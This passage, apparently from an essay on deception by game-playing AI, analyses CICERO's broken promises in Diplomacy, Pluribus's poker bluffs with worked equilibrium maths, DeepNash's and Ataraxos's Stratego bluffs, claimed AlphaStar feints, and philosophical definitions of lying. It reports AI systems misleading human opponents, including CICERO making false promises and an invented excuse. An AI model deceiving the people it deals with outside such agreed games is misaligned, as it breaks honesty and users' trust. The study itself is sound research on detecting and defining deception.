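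Of the 61 lies that the new method missed, 41 contained no proposed moves that it could extract. Like the earlier detector, it therefore handles vague promises poorly. Softmax, an AI company, avoids this problem in a version of Diplomacy for language models. Players can make pledges that a computer can check, such as staying out of a province, and the game records every broken pledge as a stab.

In a larger collection of games from Meta, the 2025 method flagged 1.4% of messages. Reviewers compared the flagged promises with the final orders and agreed with 73% of the flags. This check again tests only for broken commitments, because the reviewers could not know what the senders had planned.

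Calculating the measure of edge for CICERO's promises could help with the question that the 2024 count leaves open. Researchers could see whether the promises it broke had offered it unusually large gains from being believed. A high value would still not prove that CICERO had planned a betrayal. The method's one false alarm in the first test was Germany's promise not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre, which Germany kept even though it could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia.

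## Bluffing in poker

Unlike CICERO, which misled people with words, Libratus and Pluribus send no messages, so they can mislead an opponent only through their bets. Park and colleagues count Pluribus's bluffs as learned deception. But every good poker player bluffs, and a game small enough to solve by hand shows why.

### A game with a single bet

Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, analyse a situation that sometimes comes up in the last round of betting. One player, the bettor, holds either a hand that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose. She knows which, but her opponent knows only how likely each is. Suppose the two are equally likely and the pot contains 1 chip. The bettor can check (bet nothing) or bet 1 chip. If she checks, the better hand takes the pot. If she bets, her opponent can either fold, which gives her the pot, or call by adding 1 chip, in which case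 the better hand takes all 3 chips.

She should always bet a winner, because this costs her nothing and he may call. Deciding what to do with a loser is harder. If she never bets a loser, he will learn that a bet means a winner and will always fold. She takes the pot in half the hands and averages 0.5 chips a hand. If she bets every loser, he will always call. She gains 2 chips with each winner (the pot and his call) and loses 1 with each loser, which also averages 0.5.

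She does better by betting just enough losers that he gains nothing by calling instead of folding. Write q for the probability that she has a winner once she has bet. Calling gains him 2 chips if she is bluffing and costs him 1 if she is not. Folding gains and costs nothing. The two choices are equally good for him when

2(1 − q) − q = 0, so q = 2/3.

Two out of three of her bets must therefore be with winning hands. She bets all her winning hands and has equally many losing hands, so she should bet half of the losing hands.

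His calling rate has to make her indifferent in the same way. Suppose he calls a proportion c of her bets. Betting a loser gains her 1 chip when he folds and costs her 1 when he calls, while checking it gains nothing. Betting and checking are equally good when

(1 − c) − c = 0, so c = 1/2.

If he called less often than that, she would bet every loser. If he called more often, she would bet none.

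When both play this way, a winning hand earns her 1 chip if he folds and 2 if he calls, or 1.5 on average. A losing hand earns her nothing on average, whether or not she bets. She therefore averages 0.75 chips per hand, compared with 0.5 if she never bluffs. The extra 0.25 comes entirely from her winning hands, because he now calls half of those bets instead of folding to all of them.

He can't avoid this loss by refusing to call, because every bluff would then win her a chip and she would still average 0.75. The table shows what she earns at different bluffing rates if he knows the rate and replies as well as he can.

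| Losers she bets | His best reply | Her average |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always fold | 0.5 |
| A quarter | Always fold | 0.625 |
| Half | Fold or call | 0.75 |
| Three-quarters | Always call | 0.625 |
| All | Always call | 0.5 |

The larger her bet, the more often she should bluff. If the pot is 1 chip and the bet is b chips, she should bet b/(1 + b) of her losing hands and he should call 1/(1 + b) of the time. With a bet of 2 chips, she bluffs with two-thirds of her losing hands, he calls a third of her bets, and her average rises to about 0.83. Ferguson and Ferguson report that she should always bet the maximum in this game, and that varying her bet size with her hand is dangerous because her opponent may notice the pattern.

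Mathematicians knew about this kind of bluffing long before computers played poker well. Kuhn's 1950 paper *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* solved a game with only three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Each player puts in 1 chip, draws a card and may bet 1 more, and the higher card wins if nobody folds. With best play, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. The second player has only one optimal strategy, which includes betting a 1, the worst card, a third of the time after the first player passes. That bet is half the 2-chip pot, for which the formula above also gives a third.

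The first player can mislead in the other direction by passing with a 3, which Kuhn calls "underbidding". He also found that the bluffs disappear if the bet is twice as large as each player's first payment. A player with a 1 would then risk too much against an opponent who might hold the 3. Bluffing in poker is therefore profitable only at some stakes, and a player who simply followed the mathematics would stop bluffing when it was no longer profitable.

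### How the programs learned to bluff

Libratus and Pluribus learned through self-play by tracking regret, the running total of how much better each action would have done. The one-bet game shows how this can lead to bluffing. Suppose the copy playing the opponent calls only 30% of bets. Betting a loser then earns 0.4 chips on average and checking earns nothing, so the regret for not betting grows and the program bluffs more. Once it bets more than half of its losers, calling becomes profitable and the other copy calls more. Each rate keeps changing in response to the other, and their long-run averages settle at one half.

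Tuomas Sandholm, who built Libratus with Noam Brown, said that bluffing "is not really programmed in" (Eadicicco, 2017, *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer*). The algorithm produces a strategy from the rules of the game, and that strategy includes bluffing.

Neither program learned to bluff by copying people. Brown and Sandholm (2019) report that Pluribus computed its core strategy through self-play in eight days on a single server, at a cost of about $144 at cloud prices of the time. Brown and Sandholm (2017) say that the techniques behind Libratus use no human data, although they chose most of the bet sizes it considered by looking at what earlier poker programs did.

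During the match, Libratus used its opponents' play only to find gaps in its own strategy. Each night it calculated better replies to some of the opening-round bet sizes that the professionals had used most. Jimmy Chou, one of the professionals, complained to reporters that whenever the players found a weakness, it was gone the next day, according to SiliconANGLE (2017). Sandholm told Eadicicco that earlier systems, including his, had tried to learn opponents' weaknesses, whereas Libratus fixed its own.

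Neither program tries to judge whether a particular opponent is timid, tired or angry, but Pluribus does keep track of what its own bets reveal. At each decision, it calculates how likely it would have been to reach this point with each possible hand. This gives the probabilities that an observer who knew Pluribus's whole strategy, but saw none of the cards, would assign to its hand. Pluribus then works out what to do with each of those hands, balancing its actions so that its bets don't give its cards away, before playing the action for the hand it holds.

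### The matches and one large bluff

Libratus beat each of its four opponents in the 2017 match, and between equal players a lead as large as its overall one would arise by luck only about twice in 10,000 matches. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* reports that Dong Kim, who did best of the four, said people usually bet in one or two sizes while Libratus used "maybe 10 or 15". Libratus also shifted its bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8% in the later rounds, so the professionals had to keep adapting. SiliconANGLE reports that Kim felt as if Libratus could see his cards.

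Libratus's win rate does not show how much it gained by bluffing, and neither would a tally of the pots it won with weak hands. In the one-bet game, bluffs made at the best rate earn nothing directly. They make money when an opponent calls a strong hand, so much of the profit from bluffing would appear in the tally as profit from good cards.

Pluribus played in two kinds of match. In the better-known one, a single copy faced five professionals at a time, and a player with no real advantage would match its result about 3% of the time. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies. The copies could not team up on them, because Pluribus does not know who its opponents are. The copies won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. Elias lost 40 thousandths per hand and Ferguson lost 25, though luck could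 explain Ferguson's loss. Ferguson also co-wrote *The Endgame in Poker*, so he knew the theory of bluffing unusually well.

Both kinds of match had six players at the table, although Park and colleagues describe Pluribus's result as heads-up, or two-player. The difference matters because an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average in two-player poker. Pluribus had no such guarantee with six players, so Brown and Sandholm had to rely on the match results to show how well it played.

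*Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually* (Hernandez, 2019) describes one of Pluribus's bluffs. Pluribus held the ace and two of clubs and raised to $250 before any shared cards appeared. Two players called. Pluribus then bet in each of the three remaining rounds.

| Shared cards so far | Pot before the bet | Pluribus's bet |
|---|---|---|
| Jack, five, king | $800 | $800 |
| Jack, five, king, three | $2,400 | $2,400 |
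| Jack, five, king, three, eight | $7,200 | $6,550 (all its remaining chips) |

One opponent folded to the first of these bets. The other, Linus Loeliger, called the first two and folded to the last. He held a king and a ten, which gave him a pair of kings and the better hand. Pluribus could still have improved its hand after the first two bets, so they were not pure bluffs. A four as the last card, for example, would have given it a straight. By the final bet it had only an ace and was very unlikely to win unless Loeliger folded.

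Loeliger had to risk $6,550 to win $13,750. Calling was worthwhile if Pluribus bluffed more than about 32% of the time in that position, close to the one-third in the one-bet game. If Pluribus had balanced its bets well, calling and folding were about equally good, so Loeliger's fold was not a mistake even though he gave up the winning hand. We can't tell from one hand whether he overestimated Pluribus's cards or judged the odds correctly and was unlucky.

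### "It's really about math"

Brown told Hernandez that bluffing is "really about math", though people think of it as a human ability that depends on looking into someone's eyes. ITPro's *AI can play poker, but I'm neither shaken nor stirred* quotes him telling the BBC that the program "doesn't view it as deceptive or dishonest" and bluffs because that makes the most money. Frank Pfenning, then head of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, had earlier said of Libratus in the university's announcement that a computer "can't win at poker if it can't bluff".

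The matches support Brown's claim that bluffing requires no insight into human psychology. Mathematics can't answer the separate question of whether bluffing is deceptive. An insurance fraudster could calculate which false claims are most likely to succeed, and filing them would still be fraud. The program doesn't classify its bluffs as dishonest, but that doesn't settle the question, since a program that had learned to make false promises because they won games wouldn't classify those as dishonest either.

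Sandholm told Hernandez that in poker, "You have to think about whether your adversary is trying to deceive you."

### The case for calling it deception

Before the bettor acts in the one-bet game, her opponent thinks she has a winning hand with probability 1/2. After she bets, he should increase this to 2/3. If she is bluffing, she has a losing hand, and the probability he gives to that has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. Her bet has moved his beliefs away from the truth, and she gains from it.

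If her bet had no effect on his beliefs, he would still think she was equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand. Calling would then earn him half a chip on average, so he would always call, and she would lose 1 chip on every bluff. Because the bet does change his beliefs, he folds half the time, and she breaks even on her bluffs. Misleading him therefore gains her 1 chip per bluff.

For a poker bluff, the answer to two of the three questions about deception is clearly yes. A poker program has the truth stored when it bets, because it knows its own cards, whereas CICERO had no record of why it had been away when it made up a girlfriend as the explanation. The program's choice to bluff also depends on the bet's effect on the opponent, unlike a chess engine's choice to set a trap. If opponents could see the program's cards, they would call whenever it bet a losing hand, and self-play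 would teach it to stop bluffing.

The remaining question, whether the bluff causes a false belief, is harder.

### The case against

The opponent's new estimate of 2/3 is correct. Over 1,200 hands, the bettor gets about 600 winners and 600 losers. She bets all 600 winners and 300 of the losers, so 600 of her 900 bets are winners. An opponent who gives her a two-in-three chance of holding a winner whenever she bets has no false belief about how often she bluffs and has made no error in reasoning. He also knows that he can't tell which bets are the bluffs.

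Her betting even leaves him better informed overall, because checking 300 of her losers reveals that they are losers. One measure of this is the squared difference between his probability that she has a winner and the truth (1 for a winner, 0 for a loser). On average, this error falls from 1/4 before she acts to 1/6 afterwards. But she misleads him in the quarter of hands where she bluffs, and in those hands the error rises from 1/4 to 4/9.

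A bluff also differs in this way from CICERO's promise to support England in the North Sea. That promise would have been useless if England had known how CICERO behaved and discounted its words. A bluff still works on someone who knows the bettor's exact strategy and trusts nothing she does. Brown said on a podcast from the AI company Imbue (2023) that he and his colleagues looked for a strategy that opponents could not beat even if they knew it. The bluffer relies on her opponent not seeing her cards, which the game hides by design.

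A player who bluffs also puts chips in the pot without stating anything about her cards, so a bluff is not a lie under either the usual definition or Sobel's. Both players expected to be bluffed, but whether that makes misleading someone acceptable is a separate question from whether it happened.

In practice, no opponent is as well informed as this argument assumes. The professionals knew that Pluribus bluffed, but not how often it did so with a particular sequence of bets. They had to estimate this from the hands they saw, and a player who folds usually doesn't see the other player's cards. Their estimates may therefore have been wrong, unlike the opponent's 2/3 in the argument.

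### What each definition implies

| Definition | Is a well-balanced bluff by a program deception? |
|---|---|
| Traditional | No, unless the program intends to mislead and the opponent comes to believe it has a winner |
| Fallis and Lewis | Yes, if bets usually mean better hands |
| Sobel | Yes |
| Causal games | Yes, when the opponent folds a better hand |
| Park and colleagues | Yes, in their view, though "systematic" is a strained description |

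The traditional definition of deception requires an intention to mislead and a resulting false belief, and a program's bluff may involve neither. An opponent may fold because he thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the bluffer has the winning hand, without believing that he is beaten. A human bluffer who convinces her opponent that she has the winning hand does deceive him under this definition.

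Fallis and Lewis consider the bluff deceptive because it makes the opponent's beliefs less accurate and because self-play kept it for that reason. On their account, self-play kept the bluff because opponents were more willing to fold after seeing a bet.

Under the causal-game definition, a player who folds a better hand counts as believing that the bettor has a winning hand, because he acts as he would if he had seen a winning hand and would have called if he had seen a losing one. This is a broad use of "believe". A person who buys travel insurance acts like someone who knows that their luggage will be lost, but probably doesn't think it will be.

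Pluribus regularly bluffs to win, so Park and colleagues have some reason to call its bluffing systematic deception. But a well-balanced strategy systematically gives informed opponents accurate odds and misleads them only in hands where they are unlucky.

Sobel compares a bet with what the bettor could have done instead. If she had checked, her opponent would have known that she had a loser. After she bets, he believes there is a 1/3 chance that she has a loser and a 2/3 chance that she has a winner. These beliefs are a weighted average of knowing that she has a loser (weight 1/3) and being certain that she has a winner (weight 2/3), which fits Sobel's formula for deception.

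Sobel agrees with Fallis and Lewis about this game, but not about one where the bettor is stronger. Suppose she has a winning hand three times in four. In Ferguson and Ferguson's solution, she bets every hand and her opponent always folds, since he would lose a quarter of a chip on average by calling. He learns nothing from her bet, just as nothing can be learned from the choice of the commander who defends whether she is strong or weak. Fallis and Lewis would therefore say that she deceives nobody, while Sobel would say that she deceives him whenever she bets a losing hand, provided that a check would have revealed it.

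Sobel's answer seems better here, because it would be odd if a bluff that worked half the time were deceptive and one that always worked were not. But his answer makes deception a much milder charge than it sounds, since the charge can apply even when the other player reasons perfectly and knows the bettor's whole strategy.

### Playing on someone's mistake

Suppose the opponent in the original one-bet game wrongly thinks that the bettor bluffs with only one losing hand in ten. After a bet, he puts the chance that she has a winning hand at about 91% and always folds. If she notices, she can bet every hand and take the whole pot each time, averaging 1 chip instead of 0.75. She then has a winning hand for only half of her bets, so his estimate is badly wrong and the defence that he "knew the odds" no longer applies.

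This comes much closer to ordinary deception. He has a false belief about how she plays, as well as about her cards, and she chooses her bets because of it. She may not have caused the belief, but she helps to sustain it, because he folds every time and never sees her losing hands. If she had spent the previous hour folding weak hands to give him that impression, she would have caused it deliberately, and this would be deception even under the traditional definition.

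But a player can sometimes exploit a mistake without bluffing. Suppose the opponent thinks she bluffs constantly, so he calls every bet. Her best reply is to stop bluffing. She then bets only winning hands, he calls each time, and she again averages 1 chip. She profits from his false belief without doing anything to mislead him, so the size of her profit is a poor measure of how deceptive she has been.

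Brown and Sandholm had practical reasons for not having Pluribus exploit its opponents' habits. A player who bets every losing hand against someone who always folds will lose chips once that opponent starts to call. Except in small games, current programs also need far more hands than a human expert to learn a person's habits. Pluribus therefore kept to a fixed strategy, and Brown told Popular Science in *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* that opponents had found no effective way to adapt to the program.

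Libratus came slightly closer to exploiting its opponents. Some of the replies it calculated overnight assumed that opponents would use one particular bet size. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this could be seen as "exploitative", and they had Libratus use those replies only against opponents who made that bet most of the time. It was still adjusting to the sizes of their bets, not to how often they thought it bluffed.

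A professional who had seen Loeliger fold too often might have bluffed him for that reason. Pluribus's strategy did not depend on who its opponent was, so it would have been just as likely to bet its last $6,550 against anyone else who had played the hand the same way.

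## Concealment and feints in Stratego and StarCraft

A Stratego player has to hide the ranks of 40 pieces in a game that can last hundreds of moves, while a poker player hides two cards for a few minutes. Strong Stratego players put much of their effort into keeping ranks secret, and sometimes make a piece look stronger or weaker than it is. Faking a piece's rank is much easier to call deception than keeping it secret.

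### Hiding the true and showing the false

Studies of military deception distinguish denial, or hiding important information, from presenting misleading information. *Single Real Goal, Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning*, a paper on planning routes that disguise a destination, uses this distinction. A convoy heading for one of two towns can hide its destination by staying on a road that leads to both, or make a feint by setting off towards the wrong town and doubling back after dark. Some writers call both deception. The security researcher Heather Roff counts acts of omission as well as acts of commission, such as sending misinformation, in an article that Low (2020) reposted as *What Does Humanity Do When AI Learns To Lie?*.

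A small Stratego example quantifies the difference. Your opponent has an 8, and you both know its rank. One of your unrevealed pieces is near it. As far as your opponent knows, that piece is equally likely to be your 10, the strongest piece, or a Scout, a weak piece with rank 2. The 10 would capture the 8, and the 8 would capture the Scout.

Suppose you move the piece towards the 8 half the time, whether it is a 10 or a Scout. When your opponent sees it coming, he still puts the chance of a 10 at 50%, because you would make the move just as often with a Scout.

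Now suppose you always chase with the 10 and chase with the Scout one time in four. Over 80 games, you chase with the 10 in 40 and with the Scout in 10. An opponent who knows your habits will put the probability that a chasing piece is the 10 at 40/50, or 80%. In the ten games where it is the Scout, your chase has lowered the probability he gives to the Scout from 50% to 20%.

If you move every piece the same way, your 10 misses half its chances to catch the 8. To use strong pieces well, players usually have to move them differently from weak ones, and they can then gain by moving a weak piece as if it were strong.

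### How DeepNash learned

DeepNash learned from about 5.5 billion games against itself. Simple self-play can go round in circles. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a program that plays too much Rock teaches its copy to play Paper, which teaches the first to play Scissors, and so on. The method that Perolat and colleagues developed, Regularised Nash Dynamics, dampens these cycles by charging each player for moving away from a reference strategy. Player i's reward becomes

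rᵢ − η log(πᵢ/ρᵢ) + η log(πⱼ/ρⱼ).

Here rᵢ is the ordinary reward, πᵢ is the probability that player i's current strategy gave to the move she made, and ρᵢ is the probability that the reference strategy gives it. The last term is her opponent j's penalty, which is added to her reward, and η sets the size of the penalties. If the reference strategy plays Rock a third of the time and hers plays it two-thirds of the time, each Rock reduces her reward by η log 2. When training converges, the resulting strategy becomes the new reference and training starts again. The successive strategies approach an equilibrium.

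During a game, DeepNash's neural network takes in the position and gives a probability for each move. DeepNash does not search ahead or explicitly model its opponent's hidden pieces.

DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of the best earlier Stratego programs. Its third place on Gravon is weaker evidence of skill. Sokota and colleagues point out that most players had left the site by then, and that its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents there also did not know they were facing a bot with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to probe it for weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. Most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it, so a bluff that worked on Gravon might not have worked on them.

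### What DeepNash kept hidden

DeepNash varies its starting arrangement from game to game and chooses at random between moves that seem equally good, which stops opponents from learning its patterns. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder et al., 2022) describes a game in which DeepNash sacrificed a 7, an 8 and other pieces early on, but in doing so located the opponent's 10, 9, one 8 and two 7s while keeping its own key pieces hidden. Although the opponent had lost nothing ranked 7 or higher, DeepNash estimated its chance of winning at 70%, and it won.

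In another position, DeepNash could have captured a 6 with its 9 but gave that move no probability. The capture would have revealed the 9, and Perolat and colleagues think DeepNash probably assigned more value to keeping the 9 hidden than to taking the 6.

Unpredictability and secrecy of this kind leave an opponent ignorant without giving him a false belief, so they are not deception on the traditional definition or on Fallis and Lewis's. Chisholm and Feehan's wider definition would include them. Sobel's definition compares a move with what the player could have revealed, which worked well for poker but gives a stranger result here. Only a Scout can move more than one square at a time, so a long move identifies it. A player who moves a Scout one square could have revealed it with a longer move, and if the opponent still thinks it might be another piece, Sobel's definition counts the move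 as deceptive. Almost every one-square Scout move then becomes deception.

DeepNash's decision not to capture the 6 is harder to classify, because whether doing nothing sends a signal depends on what the opponent expects. If most players with a 9 would take the 6, an opponent who sees DeepNash leave it alone may conclude that the neighbouring piece is too weak to take it. DeepNash would then be hiding its 9 by making it look like a weaker piece.

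### Three bluffs

Perolat and colleagues also describe three positions in which DeepNash bluffed.

| DeepNash's hidden piece | What it did | What it could pass for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | Chased a known 8 | The 10 | The opponent lost their Spy to it |
| 10 | Moved without revealing itself | A weaker piece that was bluffing | The opponent tried to capture it with a known 8 |
| Scout | Came close to the opponent's 10 | The Spy | DeepNash captured a 5 a few moves later |

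The first position is the closest either Stratego program comes to clear deception. DeepNash chased the human player's 8 with an unidentified piece. Only a 9 or a 10 can chase an 8 and expect to win, and DeepNash had already lost its 9, so the player concluded that the pursuer was probably the 10. The player tried to lead it into an ambush by the Spy, which can capture a 10 if it attacks first. The pursuer was actually a Scout, and the player lost the Spy.

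This is better evidence of a false belief than a fold in poker, which may only reflect the odds. Attacking an unknown piece with a Spy makes little sense unless you think the piece is the 10, because the Spy loses to nearly everything else. The Scout must also have moved one square at a time, since a longer move would have revealed what it was.

DeepNash had access to the rank of its own piece. If its opponent had also known the rank, the chase would have been pointless, because the 8 would have turned round and captured the Scout. This makes the chase deceptive under the functional and causal-game definitions. The traditional definition also requires an intention to mislead, and the evidence for that is thin. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* distinguishes between agents that learn to deceive by trial and error and agents that target another's reasoning.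 DeepNash belongs in the first group, since no part of it infers what the opponent thinks. According to Popular Science's *Here’s how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*, its developers acknowledged that "deception" and "bluff" may refer to mental states it cannot have.

The second position is a weaker example of deception, although Perolat and colleagues describe it as pretending that a piece is weaker than it is. A 10 normally moves about boldly, and the opponent wrongly suspected a bluff. DeepNash may have benefited because players often suspect weak pieces of imitating strong ones, much as a poker player who sometimes bluffs wins more when opponents call a good hand, but it did not have to misrepresent its 10.

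In the third position, the Scout appeared to threaten the opponent's 10 but could not capture it, because only a Spy beats a 10. DeepNash took the 5 with a 7, which also kept the 5 from capturing the Scout and revealing what it was. The opponent may have believed that the Scout was the Spy, or may just have avoided the risk.

These examples were selected, as the published CICERO messages were. Perolat and colleagues do not report how often DeepNash's Scouts chased strong pieces, or how often opponents responded by capturing the Scouts. Because DeepNash randomises its moves, a few chases would happen by chance. Comparing the Scouts with other weak pieces in its self-play games would show whether DeepNash regularly used them to chase known 8s.

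### Bluffing in Ataraxos

Ataraxos, the program that beat Pim Niemeijer in 2025, is much stronger than DeepNash. Sokota and colleagues report that Ataraxos bluffs, based on what players noticed. It used some bluffs less often than people do, but it also used others that people consider too risky. Its pieces were hard to identify from their movements, and the structure of its starting arrangements was less predictable. It seemed "preternaturally lucky", with opponents making the moves it needed. Their paper describes no particular bluff and gives no frequencies, so it is better evidence that superhuman Stratego includes bluffing than of how Ataraxos bluffs.

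Some of the Stratego program's unpredictability comes from its training. The team rewarded the network that arranges the pieces for varying its choices, and penalised the network that moves them for straying too far from random legal moves. They relaxed both pressures as training went on. When they did so too quickly, the program became predictable and often easy to exploit. In the finished version, bombs enclose the flag about two-thirds of the time, so an opponent who finds a cluster of bombs cannot be sure that the flag is inside.

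Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos looks ahead. Before each move in the match with Niemeijer, it sampled possible arrangements of his hidden pieces and played out its candidate moves up to 40 turns deep, using its own network for both sides. The simulated opponent chose moves without seeing the ranks of Ataraxos's pieces. If chasing with a Scout makes that opponent run away, the search counts the resulting gain when it evaluates the chase. Ataraxos can therefore choose a bluff during the game because of how an uninformed opponent would react, although it never calculates what Niemeijer believes about its pieces.

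### If the opponent knew the strategy

Both programs aim at an equilibrium, so one could object to calling any of their moves deceptive. If weak and strong pieces chase equally often in equilibrium, an opponent who knows this cannot infer a piece's rank from a chase and is not misled by it.

That is correct if the player moves every piece alike. A Scout's chase can still succeed then, because a 50% risk of losing an 8 may be reason enough to retreat, but it exploits the opponent's ignorance rather than a false belief. However, a 10 can capture the 8 and a Scout cannot, so there is no reason to expect them to chase equally often. If the 10 chases more often, every chase by a Scout misleads the opponent as a poker bluff does, even if the opponent's estimates are accurate over many games.

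The player on Gravon was not the well-informed opponent of the objection either, and may have misjudged how often DeepNash's Scouts chased.

Researchers could test whether Ataraxos's chases are misleading in themselves or only because opponents misjudge how it plays. Sokota and colleagues trained a second network on Ataraxos's self-play games to predict the ranks of hidden pieces, and its predictions approximate those of an opponent who knows exactly how Ataraxos plays. Researchers could use this network to estimate, from Niemeijer's side of the board in the 20 published games, how likely each chasing piece was to be the 10 before and after the chase began. If the estimate stayed the same when a Scout chased, Ataraxos was only concealing the Scout's rank. If it rose, the chase would have misled even an opponent who knew the strategy. If Niemeijer fled from pieces that were probably weak by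 the network's estimate, he had misjudged how often Ataraxos bluffs.

### Did AlphaStar feint?

In StarCraft II, two players build bases and armies in real time, and a "fog of war" hides any part of the map that a player's units cannot see. A player can send troops towards one base to draw the defenders there and then attack another. Park and colleagues write that AlphaStar's "game data demonstrate" that it learned to do this.

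Park and colleagues cite no game, replay or moment in which AlphaStar feinted. Their source is Kelsey Piper's *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game* (2019), a Vox news article about the matches that DeepMind presented that January. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company's account of those matches, mentions early rushes and the sacrifice of two flying units to disrupt an enemy's economy, but no feint. The main text of the scientific paper by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, does not mention one either. AlphaStar may well have feinted, and someone could check the replays of all 11 games, which DeepMind released. For now, the evidence is much weaker than for DeepNash's bluffs, where the positions and ranks are on record.

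Park and colleagues add that these deceptive abilities helped AlphaStar defeat 99.8% of active players. That figure is a ranking, not a count of people it beat. It also comes from a later version of AlphaStar than the one in the Vox article. The later version trained for 44 days and played all three of the game's races, while the earlier one trained for 14 days and played only one.

A feint is also hard to recognise. An army that marches on a base and turns back may have been meant as a distraction, or it may have been making a real attack until the defences came into view. CICERO's planner computed a move that researchers can compare with its messages, but AlphaStar's network outputs only its next action, so there is no stored plan to show whether an attack was a feint.

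Researchers could rerun the program from just before the march to help tell a feint from a real attack. In one test, they could remove the enemy lookouts that AlphaStar had seen along the route. If the army still set out, it was probably attacking, since a feint is useless unless the enemy sees it and a real attack gains from surprise. They could also remove the defenders and see whether the army went in. This test is less reliable, because a good player will turn a feint into an attack when nobody responds.

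Forum comments suggest more ordinary explanations for an army that turns back. A poster in the thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* thought AlphaStar was almost perfect at predicting who would win a battle, which would lead it to call off many attacks. A comment under *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* recalls that in its one loss, to the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, AlphaStar followed his flying transport with three units that could not shoot at it. An observer looking for deception could have taken this for a deliberate plan.

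AlphaStar might also have copied any feint it made. It began by imitating recorded human games, and later training penalised it for departing from what it had learned from them. Vinyals and colleagues report that a version trained only by imitation already ranked above 84% of human players.

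## Whether a game's rules can make a false statement honest

If AlphaStar did feint, its opponents had little reason to feel cheated, because feints are an ordinary part of StarCraft. People defend poker bluffs, Stratego ruses and Diplomacy lies similarly, by saying that everyone who plays has agreed that the others may mislead them.

This defence combines the claim that a trick the rules allow is not deception with the claim that it is deception but wrongs nobody. The second claim is easier to defend. A boxer who steps into the ring accepts that his opponent will punch him, so the punches are not assault, but they are still punches. Similarly, a Diplomacy player who leaves a border empty because of a false promise has a false belief, even if she agreed to rules that allow false promises and could have avoided the belief by expecting the lie.

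The psychologist Paul Ekman writes that poker's rules "notify the players that deception will occur", and concludes that a bluff is not a lie. His conclusion is only about lying, and he assumes that bluffs deceive.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius went further and held that a lie violates the hearer's right to judge freely, so nobody can lie to a person who has consented to hearing untruths. But Diplomacy players do not give up their judgement when they join, since they spend much of the game deciding whose promises to believe. Grotius also wrote that "no Wrong is done to him that is willing", which is a better reason to call a permitted lie harmless than to deny that it is a lie.

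### Lying with permission

In *What is Lying?*, Don Fallis (2009) says that people lie when they state something they believe to be false, while believing that the conversation has a norm against doing so. The norm comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who listed it among the unspoken rules that make conversation work. Fallis's definition does not require an intention to deceive.

An actor who says on stage that he is the Prince of Denmark isn't lying, because the norm doesn't apply to a performance. Detectives who falsely tell a suspect that his fingerprints are on the murder weapon are lying, because they choose to break a norm that applies to them. Fallis also discusses *Liar's Club*, a television show on which celebrities gave bizarre explanations of unusual objects and contestants guessed which celebrity was telling the truth. The celebrities had permission to break the norm, and Fallis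 says a contestant would be crazy to complain, but he says those who gave false explanations still lied.

A false promise in Diplomacy is more like a false statement on *Liar's Club* than a line in a play. The rules let players break agreements, but they don't require anyone to treat messages as lines from a script. Players ask each other about their plans and act on the answers. They also send complaints such as "you lied to me last turn", which would make no sense if the norm against saying what you believe is false did not apply. On Fallis's account, someone who promises support while planning an attack tells a lie that the rules permit, but someone who means the promise and later breaks it has not lied.

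Fallis accepts the usual view that a poker bluff is not a lie, because it states nothing. He compares it to packing a suitcase to make someone think you are leaving on a trip. DeepNash chasing an 8 with a Scout is similar. Banning the bet or the chase would not make it a lie, and either could still deceive someone.

Fallis later accepted, in *Lying as a Violation of Grice's First Maxim of Quality*, that his 2009 definition wrongly counts some statements as lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a replacement from 2012, under which a person lies if they say something they believe is false and intend to communicate something false by saying it. This definition doesn't mention norms, so under it a Diplomacy player who makes a false promise and wants the listener to take it at face value is lying, even if the rules allow it.

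Under the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition, whether a false statement is a lie depends more on context. According to *Lying and Deception*, a review of his 2010 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a liar must "warrant" the truth of a false statement, which means promising or guaranteeing, openly or implicitly, that it is true. Carson imagines two "hardened" negotiators who routinely misstate the prices they would accept. Each knows the other does this, and neither objects. When one falsely says "That is the highest I can go", he does not guarantee that it is true, so he is not lying.

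Two Diplomacy veterans could reach the same understanding, but their promises would then be of little use to either of them. More often, a player who promises support wants an ally to rely on the promise. In Carson's terms, that makes the promise a guarantee, and it is a lie if it is false. A bet or a chase isn't a lie because it states nothing that a player could guarantee.

If a listener's distrust cancels the guarantee in Carson's definition, a notoriously dishonest player cannot lie to people who know their reputation. Carson criticised Chisholm and Feehan's definition for this result, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that his own shares it. A Diplomacy player could then lie so often that their later false promises would no longer count as lies, although nobody would call that player honest.

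### A promise needs believers

In the earlier example of an offer from Italy, France expected a score of 0.15 if it ignored the offer, 0.20 if it accepted and Italy kept its word, and 0.08 if it accepted and Italy did not. Suppose Italy keeps such promises with probability p. France does better by accepting when

0.20p + 0.08(1 − p) > 0.15, so p > 7/12.

If France knows that Italy keeps fewer than about 58% of these promises, it should ignore them all, and Italy can then no longer gain from a false one. Poker bluffs also work only if the bettor has strong hands often enough. But a bet forces the opponent to pay or fold, while a promise affects the board only if somebody believes it.

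Diplomacy players negotiate and often act on what they hear, so they must still expect a fair amount of truth. This is a problem for the claim that a false promise isn't a lie if the rules permit it. If the rules cancelled the norm against false statements altogether, promises would tell players nothing and they would have no reason to negotiate. Fallis reports a similar argument from Kant, who thought that if everyone lied whenever it was to their advantage, nobody would trust anyone and lying would be pointless.

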